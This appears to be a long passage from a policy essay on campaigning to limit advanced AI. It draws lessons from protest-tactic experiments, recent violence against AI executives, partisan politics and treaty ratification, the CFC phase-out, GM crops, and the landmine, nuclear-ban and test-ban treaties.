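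People who had read about the radical tactics supported the peaceful second group slightly more, at 5.25 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.01. Support for the radical group itself was 2.99, compared with 3.94 for the same group with peaceful tactics. The moderates therefore gained about a quarter as much support as the radicals lost.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 49 to 53. In both experiments, support rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect that was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

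Only the first group's tactics increased support for the second. Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's goal, for example between ending all fossil fuel use within a year and gradually ending it in cars and heating over fifteen years. The extreme goal reduced support for the first group but did not increase support for the second. If the result carries over to AI, demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence won't by itself make a two-year pause more popular.

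The experiments favoured the moderates in one way, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. Every participant also read about another group first, either radical or peaceful, so the results don't show whether moderates would do better with no other group at all.

### Evidence from real protests

In November 2022 the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. The research group Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and had the pollster YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil that week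 also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest and so has reason to favour the result.

A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and may explain much of the increase. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points and support for Friends of the Earth by 0.06. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, so awareness accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.06. Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil had no clear link with support for climate policies, though the slight trend was negative. People who already disliked environmental groups seemed to turn a little further against such policies.

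A larger experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey of 8,001 French citizens who learned about either a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Extreme tactics reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the losses grew as the tactics became more extreme. In two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, the activists lost support but the wider movement did not, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

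In the experiments, radical tactics consistently reduced support for the groups that used them. The evidence is mixed on whether other groups gained support, and none of these studies found that radical tactics raised overall support for the policy. This last result matters most for a movement that wants a treaty, because a more popular PauseAI is useful only if it makes limits on AI more popular too.

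Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI protests. The closest research, also by Social Change Lab, is about messages. According to Transformer, it found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

The moderates' gain probably depends on the public seeing them as separate from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates could gain more by openly distancing themselves, and that opponents could cancel or reverse the effect by persuading people that the groups belong together, but they tested neither idea. Leicht thinks people won't see AI groups as separate because most know little about them, the groups share funders, and an opponent can easily trace the money. Just Stop Oil had the advantage that about 87% of British adults had heard of it even before the motorway protest, and many knew Friends of the Earth as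 a separate group. Few people could explain how PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race differ.

### Violence

On 10 April 2026, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk from AI. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

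The suspect in the firebombing had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people outside the movement were less troubled, and some social media users joked about the attack or asked how to pay the suspect's bail.

In the 2022 experiments, moderates gained support even when radicals threw stones, but the two groups were clearly separate. The San Francisco suspect had used a moderate group's chat server, which lets opponents link the group to him. PauseAI now promises to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence, and its leaders think being associated with violence would be catastrophic if they responded slowly.

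The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, the former television producer John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

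Transformer's article argues that warnings about extinction don't reliably produce violence, since decades of similar warnings about the climate have not put oil executives in great danger. It adds that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. This is plausible, but the suspect had already found an organised group, and posting in its chat evidently didn't restrain him. Local groups that meet in person might notice that a member is becoming dangerous sooner than the moderators of a large chat server.

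### Party politics and the two-thirds vote

A movement can gain power quickly by attaching itself to a political party. A party that adopts the issue supplies candidates, money and voters who already trust the party. This may be enough for national or state rules, because one party can often pass a law without the other. But a treaty needs the votes of 67 of the 100 US senators, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

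Suppose party A has 53 senators and party B has 47, and a little under half of each party favours limits on AI, with 24 supporters in A and 21 in B, or 45 in all. Campaigners then make the issue a cause of party A. Support rises to 50 senators in A and falls to 5 in B, for a total of 55. That is a majority for a national law, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. Approving a treaty would take 67 votes if all senators voted, 12 more than the supporters have. If campaigners had instead won over 37 senators from A and 33 from B, they would have 70 votes, enough to pass a law or approve a treaty.

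Partisanship also makes agreements less durable. A president can bypass the Senate's two-thirds vote by signing an executive agreement, but a successor from the other party could drop it. China would have little reason to dismantle a training programme in return for a promise that might last only until the next election.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* warns that AI safety could become a partisan issue, as climate change did. The remedies for climate change threatened particular industries, which spent decades presenting those remedies as left-wing, even though protecting the planet sounds like a cause for everyone. Activists made this easier by taking positions on many other left-wing causes. The essay compares AI campaigners who take up unrelated causes to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform. It recommends that AI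 safety organisations and their public representatives avoid unrelated issues, and that the organisations cultivate supporters in both parties.

A commenter on the essay replied that the left already wants to restrict AI and that courting Republicans means courting people who want to build it faster. The commenter also blamed distrust of the left for leading safety-minded people to join AI companies instead of fighting them. The essay's author answered that many on the left doubt AI will ever be powerful enough to be an extinction risk, while Republicans such as Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis have shown serious concern about it.

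The author's argument is the stronger one for a treaty, because the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify one can't come from the left alone. This is less clear for state laws, because one party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office. The parties have not yet divided firmly over AI, and about half of Americans agree with neither party on it. But Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa, the two candidates who made data centres central to their winning campaigns in November 2026, are both Democrats. If opposition to data centres becomes a Democratic cause, a coalition built around it could make a treaty harder to ratify even as it wins elections.

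Another commenter expected the split to be between nationalists and internationalists. A nationalist might support restricting American technology companies but refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Campaigners could then have large majorities in both parties for national rules and still lose the treaty vote.

### Confronting companies or working with them

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. Some were from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and presumably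 objected to Anthropic for other reasons.

In the statement, the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The criticism came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, so it had a chance of reaching investors. If campaigners excuse a company because it talks about danger, any company can easily escape pressure by doing so.

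Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. Dario Amodei's September essay also persuaded those rivals to endorse a slower pace, which no march has done. People who want negotiated limits may therefore hesitate to weaken the company that has argued most openly for such limits. If they attack it, its rivals could conclude that admitting the danger only attracts criticism.

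These positions are easier to reconcile if campaigners criticize specific conduct. Anthropic could respond by restoring a commitment, admitting outside evaluators or signing a binding conditional promise, and critics could give it credit for doing so. If campaigners call the company unsafe in general, it has fewer ways to respond short of leaving the race. Campaigners who think the race itself is the danger may want it to leave.

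PauseAI US has gone further and criticised individuals. Its head, Holly Elmore, tells people on social media that working for an AI company is morally wrong, and has said that her posts represent the worldview her organisation wants to express. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's article, Dave Kasten complained that she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked people who lobby Congress for AI safety, and had attacked Anthropic's Amanda Askell so unfairly that Eliezer Yudkowsky objected. He argued that such attacks made it hard for others to work with PauseAI US.

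Alvaro Cuba, who raises funds for PauseAI US, defended the policy of confronting people who join AI companies. He said that new employees otherwise hear nothing but praise online, and that joining is especially hard to justify for someone who believes the companies may destroy humanity. Another commenter, who had read Elmore's posts, found the challenge useful even without fully agreeing with it. Cuba also said that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff, not Elmore's posts.

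Shame could slow a company if it led enough skilled people to refuse to work there. But it mostly affects people who already worry about the danger. If they leave or never apply, the company may replace them with people who worry less, and it loses employees who might have argued for caution or reported a broken promise. However, a resignation such as Jacob Coxon's can do more to alarm the public than years of quiet work inside the company, and employees who never hear criticism are less likely to resign.

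The dispute also affects groups that had no part in it. PauseAI's global organisation says that PauseAI US is separate, with different leaders and a different approach. A commenter on the article replied that whatever either group does will reflect on the other as long as they share a name. Moderates have the same problem with radicals, but here the more confrontational group uses the moderate group's name. Maxime Fournes says that some scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, already keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position.

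AI company staff are more useful to a movement seeking negotiated limits as allies than as targets. More than a thousand of them have asked the US government to develop ways of slowing AI, and they know what a company could hide from an inspector. MIRI's draft treaty relies partly on whistleblowers to expose secret training, and engineers may be less willing to contact inspectors if the movement has treated people in their job with hostility.

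## When some countries move first: CFCs, GM crops, landmines and the nuclear ban

Campaigners who cannot yet get a treaty between the United States and China may still win a restriction in one country, or persuade a group of smaller countries to adopt one. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how other countries react. They may copy the restriction, ignore it, or take over the business it drives away. Governments have reacted in all three ways to earlier limits on chemicals, crops and weapons.

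### The American ban on CFC sprays

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

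According to a first-hand account in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the two chemists took their findings to policymakers and journalists as well as other scientists because they thought nothing else would make society act. Environmental groups also publicised the danger, including the NRDC, which a decade later set up seismographs near the Soviet nuclear test site.

Companies responded to worried shoppers before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which threatened up to a quarter of the CFC business at DuPont, the American chemical company that was the world's largest CFC producer. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that more than 200,000 American jobs were at stake. It also promised to stop making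 CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels on them. On 17 March 1978 three federal agencies began a nationwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays, according to EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*. Sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because manufacturers already had other propellants.

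Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European countries with big producers did not. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays, and the American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in their use in American sprays, so the ban had delayed the damage by some years but not stopped it.

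It also took the issue out of the news. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses, DuPont helped organise a lobby against the plan, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the public had already lost so much interest that the lobby was hardly necessary. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

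### From DuPont's change of mind to a worldwide phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody yet knew why, but a "hole" was far easier to picture than a slow decline. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, EPA officials said that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from building up, and DuPont's managers came to expect strict American rules. In June 1986 DuPont's own scientists began a review, which found that growing production would destroy a significant amount of ozone. In September the company backed an international limit.

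DuPont also expected to make money from a treaty. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies knew how to make them. Customers could afford the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. The restrictions had to cover Europe too, or DuPont would again lose customers to ICI and Atochem. Its support for a treaty depended on American officials making sure that European producers gained no advantage.

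Domestic pressure helped produce an international agreement because DuPont preferred a compromise treaty to a stricter American law that would bind it and not its rivals. The Rapid Transition Alliance, which collects examples of fast social change, gives some of the credit to the 1978 ban, arguing that it spurred innovation that DuPont could later export. The dates only partly support this. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but then shelved its research until 1986. The threat of further American rules seems to have mattered more than the 1978 ban.

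Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to start cutting until countries that made up most of the market had agreed to do the same.

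The treaty also made staying out costly. Within a year after it took effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and they later extended this ban to products such as refrigerators. After 1978, European companies had profited when American ones withdrew, but a country that refused to join the treaty would lose customers. The negotiator in charge of the American position on production limits also handled the articles on trade and on developing countries, according to an interview published by ADST, an oral history project on diplomacy.

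The evidence soon became much stronger. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft linked chlorine to the ozone hole, and in March 1988 an expert panel found that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe suggest that there was little need to, because the company had bet on substitutes two years earlier.

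DuPont kept its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs, but it decided for itself when the evidence was good enough, and it did so only when stopping had become profitable. AI companies that promise to stop at some level of danger could delay in the same way unless somebody else decides when they have reached that level.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries pointed out that industrial countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem, and they got a fund to help them pay for the change. In 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to move faster, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

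Falkner attributes much of this tightening to decisions inside companies. Thirteen producers pooled their safety tests of CFC substitutes while competing fiercely to sell them. DuPont's research budget for substitutes grew from $30 million in 1988 to $45 million in 1989. Electronics manufacturers that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards switched to water-based solutions, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Each success made a stricter deadline look feasible to governments, but also gave companies influence over what the treaty left out. The omissions included HCFCs, which companies were keen to sell as substitutes even though they also damage ozone, but less than CFCs do.

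Harrison thinks protest raised the probability of the national bans of the 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points and of the 1990 tightening by 1 to 10 points. For 1990, he points to a Friends of the Earth boycott, after which the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition, though he grants that the companies may have had commercial reasons. The lower range for 1990 is plausible because by then producers were also pushing for tighter limits.

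Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary, so it would be a mistake to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. Without the scientists, nobody would have known about the danger. Campaigners made it an issue for shoppers and kept up the threat of an American law. The substitutes made a phase-out affordable and turned the most powerful opponent into a supporter, and the trade rules made it unprofitable to stay out.

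The United States also had less to lose than a government that halts AI. Harrison cites an estimate that if the country had carried out the Montreal Protocol on its own, it would have gained $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. In the race game, by contrast, a government that stopped alone got the worst result.

### GM crops in Europe and elsewhere

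European campaigners won a stronger restriction on genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered to give them new traits, but it did not spread in the same way. European opinion turned against these crops between 1996 and 1999, although no disaster involving them had occurred. Harrison points to mad cow disease, which had shaken trust in food safety, and to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Environmental and consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations joined the campaign, and they talked less about risk than about injustice and the power of Monsanto, the best-known producer. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign but failed to persuade the public.

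In June 1999 five European Union governments declared they would block approvals of new GM crops, and the EU approved none until 2004. Harrison estimates that protest made this halt 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, a higher figure than he gives for CFCs or for Reagan's change of course on nuclear weapons.

Outside Europe, farmers planted about 40 million hectares of GM crops in 1999 and about 190 million in 2019, mostly in North and South America and India. Europe now has about 0.05% of the total. Farmers elsewhere liked crops that were easier to weed or needed less insecticide, and they could still sell the harvest, because most of it became animal feed, cooking oil or cotton. Europe kept importing GM soya to feed its pigs and chickens, so its governments' restrictions on planting gave foreign farmers little reason to stop growing GM crops.

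European buyers had more influence over wheat, which people eat directly. In 2004 Monsanto abandoned a GM wheat after North American farmers worried that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Argentina approved another GM wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it. A restriction in one country can therefore change what producers do in another, provided buyers are willing to refuse the product.

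The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later, a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay in approving GM products. It also ruled against bans by six member countries because they were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or require governments to let farmers plant them.

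The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. The EU had already resumed approvals, and in 2015 it allowed member countries to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, which more than half of them did. A large market can withstand losing a trade case, but a small country that depends on exports to the United States might find it harder, and the threat of a case could stop it from restricting AI at all.

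Europeans who disliked GM crops still got much of what they wanted, because few such crops were grown or sold in Europe. A country that banned superintelligence while others built it would not have that consolation.

### Weapons treaties without the leading powers

Campaigners against landmines tried another way of moving first, a treaty among willing countries. Talks in the mid-1990s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision, had produced only weak rules for antipersonnel mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. Supportive governments worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes it as a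 network active in more than 100 countries. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, but the other governments refused, and it did not join the treaty.

The treaty gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear their minefields. It took effect fifteen months after the signing, faster than any other modern treaty, according to Common Dreams (2010). Twenty years later, another network of campaigners and another group of mostly smaller countries tried the same approach with nuclear weapons.

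| | Landmine treaty | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1997 | 2017, by 122 votes to 1 |
| In force | March 1999 | January 2021 |
| Members in 2026 | 162 | More than 70 |
| Leading powers outside | The United States, Russia, China and India | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| What members gave up | Millions of mines, many ready for use | Mostly nothing, since they had no nuclear weapons |

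The landmine treaty influenced some governments that never signed it. The United States limited its use of antipersonnel mines in stages, and in 2022 President Biden announced a ban on American use, production and transfers, with an exception for Korea. The United States had no legal duty to adopt these limits or to keep them. In 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine despite his policy, and in December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the general prohibition on their use, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington.

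Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* credits the treaty with contributing to a near-global end to the use of antipersonnel mines. The organisation clears minefields and supports the treaty, so it has reason to rate the treaty highly, but few governments have used these mines since 1999. Mines and leftover explosives still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, neither of them a member, accounted for about half of these casualties, according to figures in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Governments that expect to fight are less likely to sign, so these figures do not show that joining would have prevented the casualties.

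The campaigners also took on much of the work of checking compliance. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, and governments report on their own stockpiles. Every year the campaign's researchers publish the Landmine Monitor, which covers both members and non-members. The 2026 edition documented that Ukraine, a member, had made mines with 3D printers and dropped them from drones. It also reported photographic evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

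Campaigners could publish a similar yearly account of AI development without waiting for a treaty. They could compare companies' promises with their new models and count large data centres, which are hard to hide. But although researchers can photograph the casualties and fragments a mine leaves, they cannot see from outside a data centre what its chips are calculating. An AI monitor could embarrass a government that openly broke its word, but it would probably miss a secret training run.

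Five countries have become the first to withdraw from the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine could not simply leave, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. It announced instead that it had suspended the treaty, but the other members rejected the suspension.

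The other 161 members have stayed, and Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. But the countries that left had the most reason to fear a neighbour that had never accepted the rule. A ban on superintelligence without China or the United States would face the same kind of strain from the start, and its members would have to decide whether to stay without waiting for an invasion.

The nuclear ban treaty has had less effect on the countries outside it. Its supporters hoped to make nuclear weapons shameful, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them. The United States took the treaty seriously enough in 2020 to urge members to withdraw their ratifications. But no nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of it. Kazakhstan and South Africa, which are members, got rid of theirs more than twenty years before the treaty existed.

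Armies could give up antipersonnel mines more easily than nuclear weapons because they had other ways to defend a border, though countries next to Russia no longer think those other ways are good enough. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons see no substitute for them, and a government that expects superintelligence to decide future wars would probably see no substitute for it either.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, have now reached a similar point. They take place under the same convention whose members failed to agree on a landmine ban, and any of its 128 members can still block a decision. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and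 five other countries then proposed starting the negotiations at a conference in Geneva in November, but the conference only extended expert discussions until 2028. The experts will then recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Campaigners have suggested moving to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. The nuclear ban treaty began there, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty negotiated that way.

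### Substitutes for frontier AI

People who relied on CFCs lost little when they switched, because a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. Some users of AI could switch as easily. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, can buy a system that only does that. But there is no obvious substitute for the more powerful models that companies have promised their investors, and Harrison gives this as one reason to be pessimistic about AI campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up the product they expect to make the most money from, whereas DuPont barely made money on the one it gave up.

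Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for companies that would gain more from a rule than their competitors, so that "the green and the greedy" can work together. In AI these might be companies that build specialised systems, audit models or make devices for monitoring chips. A developer that can't afford the next generation of training might also welcome a limit on training. But DuPont's support mattered because it dominated its industry, and these companies don't dominate theirs. Nvidia dominates the chip market, but it would lose sales.

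The threat of a national law might still push AI companies to support a treaty, as it did DuPont. If OpenAI expected Congress to stop it whatever Chinese companies did, it would have a strong reason to lobby for a treaty that stopped them too. But it would have the same reason to spend money on defeating the law. DuPont tried that for years, and changed course when it expected to lose and had something else to sell. AI companies may also come to expect defeat if the movement grows, but it is harder to see what else they would have to sell.

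### Where the work would go

A country that moves first also has to consider how much of the work it forbids will move abroad, and who will do it there. Suppose the country hosts a quarter of the world's dangerous AI development. If its ban ended that work, the danger would fall by 25%. But if 40% of the work moved to developers who were one and a half times as dangerous for the same amount of work, they would add back 15 percentage points, leaving a reduction of 10. In general, a ban reduces the danger only if the share of the work that moves, multiplied by how many times as dangerous it becomes, is less than one. With 40% moving, the work would have to become two and a half times as dangerous to cancel the whole benefit.

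A kilogram of CFCs does the same damage whether it comes from France or Delaware, so production that moves abroad to escape a ban is just as harmful as before. A British ban on training powerful models might similarly move the work without making it much safer, since many of Google DeepMind's researchers could move to California and work for the same company under much the same rules. If the United States stopped, the lead would eventually pass to Chinese companies, and people disagree about whether they would be more or less careful than American ones.

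The calculation leaves out how one country's stopping would affect the pace of the others. A leading country that stops could slow the others by easing the pressure on them, or speed them up by giving them a chance to win. And if one reckless company is enough to cause a catastrophe, cutting dangerous work by a tenth may only postpone it. Even so, a delay could be valuable if governments used it to agree on limits.

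### What middle powers could withhold

Countries other than the United States and China have more influence over AI than they have over nuclear weapons. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea supplies most of the fast memory that goes with them, and Japan makes many of the materials and tools. Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might join the American and Chinese council in their proposed treaty.

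If these countries acted together, they could try to apply the Montreal Protocol's approach to CFC trade to chips, selling advanced chips and equipment only to countries that accepted limits on training and trading freely among themselves. American companies could not replace these suppliers quickly. China already lacks ASML's best machines and is building its own industry, so the embargo would hurt it less. A coalition that wanted to slow both countries might therefore mainly slow the United States, which again raises the danger of giving China the lead.

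Such an embargo would also take time to work, because companies could go on training with the chips they already have. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and ASML depends on American parts, so Washington could retaliate. Scher and colleagues also warn that the bottlenecks in chip supply may loosen the longer an agreement takes, which gives middle powers a reason to use their leverage soon.

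The European Union could use its market of about 450 million people instead. A ban on training powerful models inside the EU would affect few of the world's most capable ones, just as Europe's halt on GM crops did not stop Brazilian farmers from planting them. A ban on selling those models in Europe would go further, but companies could still develop them for customers elsewhere or for their own research. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept developing it. The strictest option would be to refuse any product from a company that trained a model above a set ceiling anywhere in the world. This would put much more money at stake, but it would also invite American tariffs and a trade dispute. Judging by the GM ruling, the EU should have a careful risk assessment ready first.

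Researchers give governments less leverage than chips or customers do. Britain, Canada and France have trained or employed many leading AI scientists, but a government that restricted their work could not easily stop them from leaving.

A treaty among countries that hold none of these things would resemble the nuclear ban. Its members would promise not to build something they could not build anyway. The treaty might still help make the race look shameful, but the nuclear experience gives little reason to expect that it would make the two leading powers stop.

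### Whether to move first

The best argument for moving first is that some country has to show that restraint is possible. A country that moved first would also gain practice in supervising a halt. Its companies, once restricted, would want their foreign rivals to face the same rules, as DuPont did. If the United States moved first, suspicious Chinese officials would find its offer of a joint halt more believable.

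But a country that moves first gives up a concession it could have traded in negotiations, and its voters may think the problem is solved, as Americans seem to have done after the ban on CFC sprays. If its rivals take the lead, opponents of limits elsewhere will cite the failure for years. These drawbacks are greatest for a leading country that stops all its AI work at once. They are small for rules on disclosure and inspection, which hardly affect the race, and for countries such as Britain, which would give up less of the lead and could still influence what larger countries consider normal.

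The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to get some of the benefits of moving first with fewer of the drawbacks. A legislature could pass a ceiling on training now but have it take effect only when enough other countries had adopted the same law. The Protocol took effect only after countries with two thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it. Two thirds of the world's AI computing power would be too low a threshold, because the United States by most estimates hosts well over half and could meet it almost alone. To keep an American ceiling from starting before a Chinese one, the law would have to name both countries or set the threshold so high that neither could meet it without the other.

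## Partial agreements, lost momentum and capture

After the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, most Americans stopped thinking about the ozone layer, even though other uses of CFCs kept growing. The movement against AI risk could lose its supporters in the same way if governments gave it part of what it wanted. Even if it kept them, companies or officials could use the new rules for their own purposes.

### How a concession ends pressure

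A large danger often comes with a smaller harm that people can see. The visible harm attracts supporters who would not have joined over the danger alone, and it gives reporters something to write about. A government under pressure looks for the smallest concession that will calm people, which is often to stop the visible harm. Many supporters then leave, some because they got what they wanted and others because they expect the rest to follow. News coverage falls, so few newcomers replace them. Meanwhile, the government and its rivals can continue the dangerous work in ways that hardly anyone notices.

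Suppose 100,000 people campaign, 60,000 because of a harm they can see and 40,000 because of a greater danger they can't. The government would accept strict limits only if it faced at least 80,000 campaigners. If it stops the visible harm and the 60,000 go home, the remaining 40,000 are too few to win the strict limits. They could still succeed if the concession also cut the number needed to 40,000, for example by appointing inspectors or by showing officials that the other side keeps its word.

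With AI, the concession might be a ban on selling models that help hackers, while companies keep training more powerful ones for their own use.

### The fallout protests

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests is the best-documented case of such a concession. In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their bombs in the open air. An American test series in 1954 scattered radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and that strontium-90, which collects in bones, began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959.

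The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement. A later advertisement showed the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally in May 1960. Many campaigners wanted to end the arms race, but fallout affected the public more directly because it got into their food.

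President Eisenhower felt public pressure to stop nuclear testing. When weapons scientists urged him in 1957 to continue, he replied that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms" (Wittner, 2013, *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests from November 1958 to September 1961 (Acronym Institute, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*). No treaty required the suspension, and in late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted it to continue.

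The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in the autumn of 1961. President Kennedy responded with underground tests but waited nearly eight months before testing in the atmosphere again. In November 1962 he asked Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, to persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders, then convinced Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech, which Cousins helped to write and Kennedy delivered in June 1963. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

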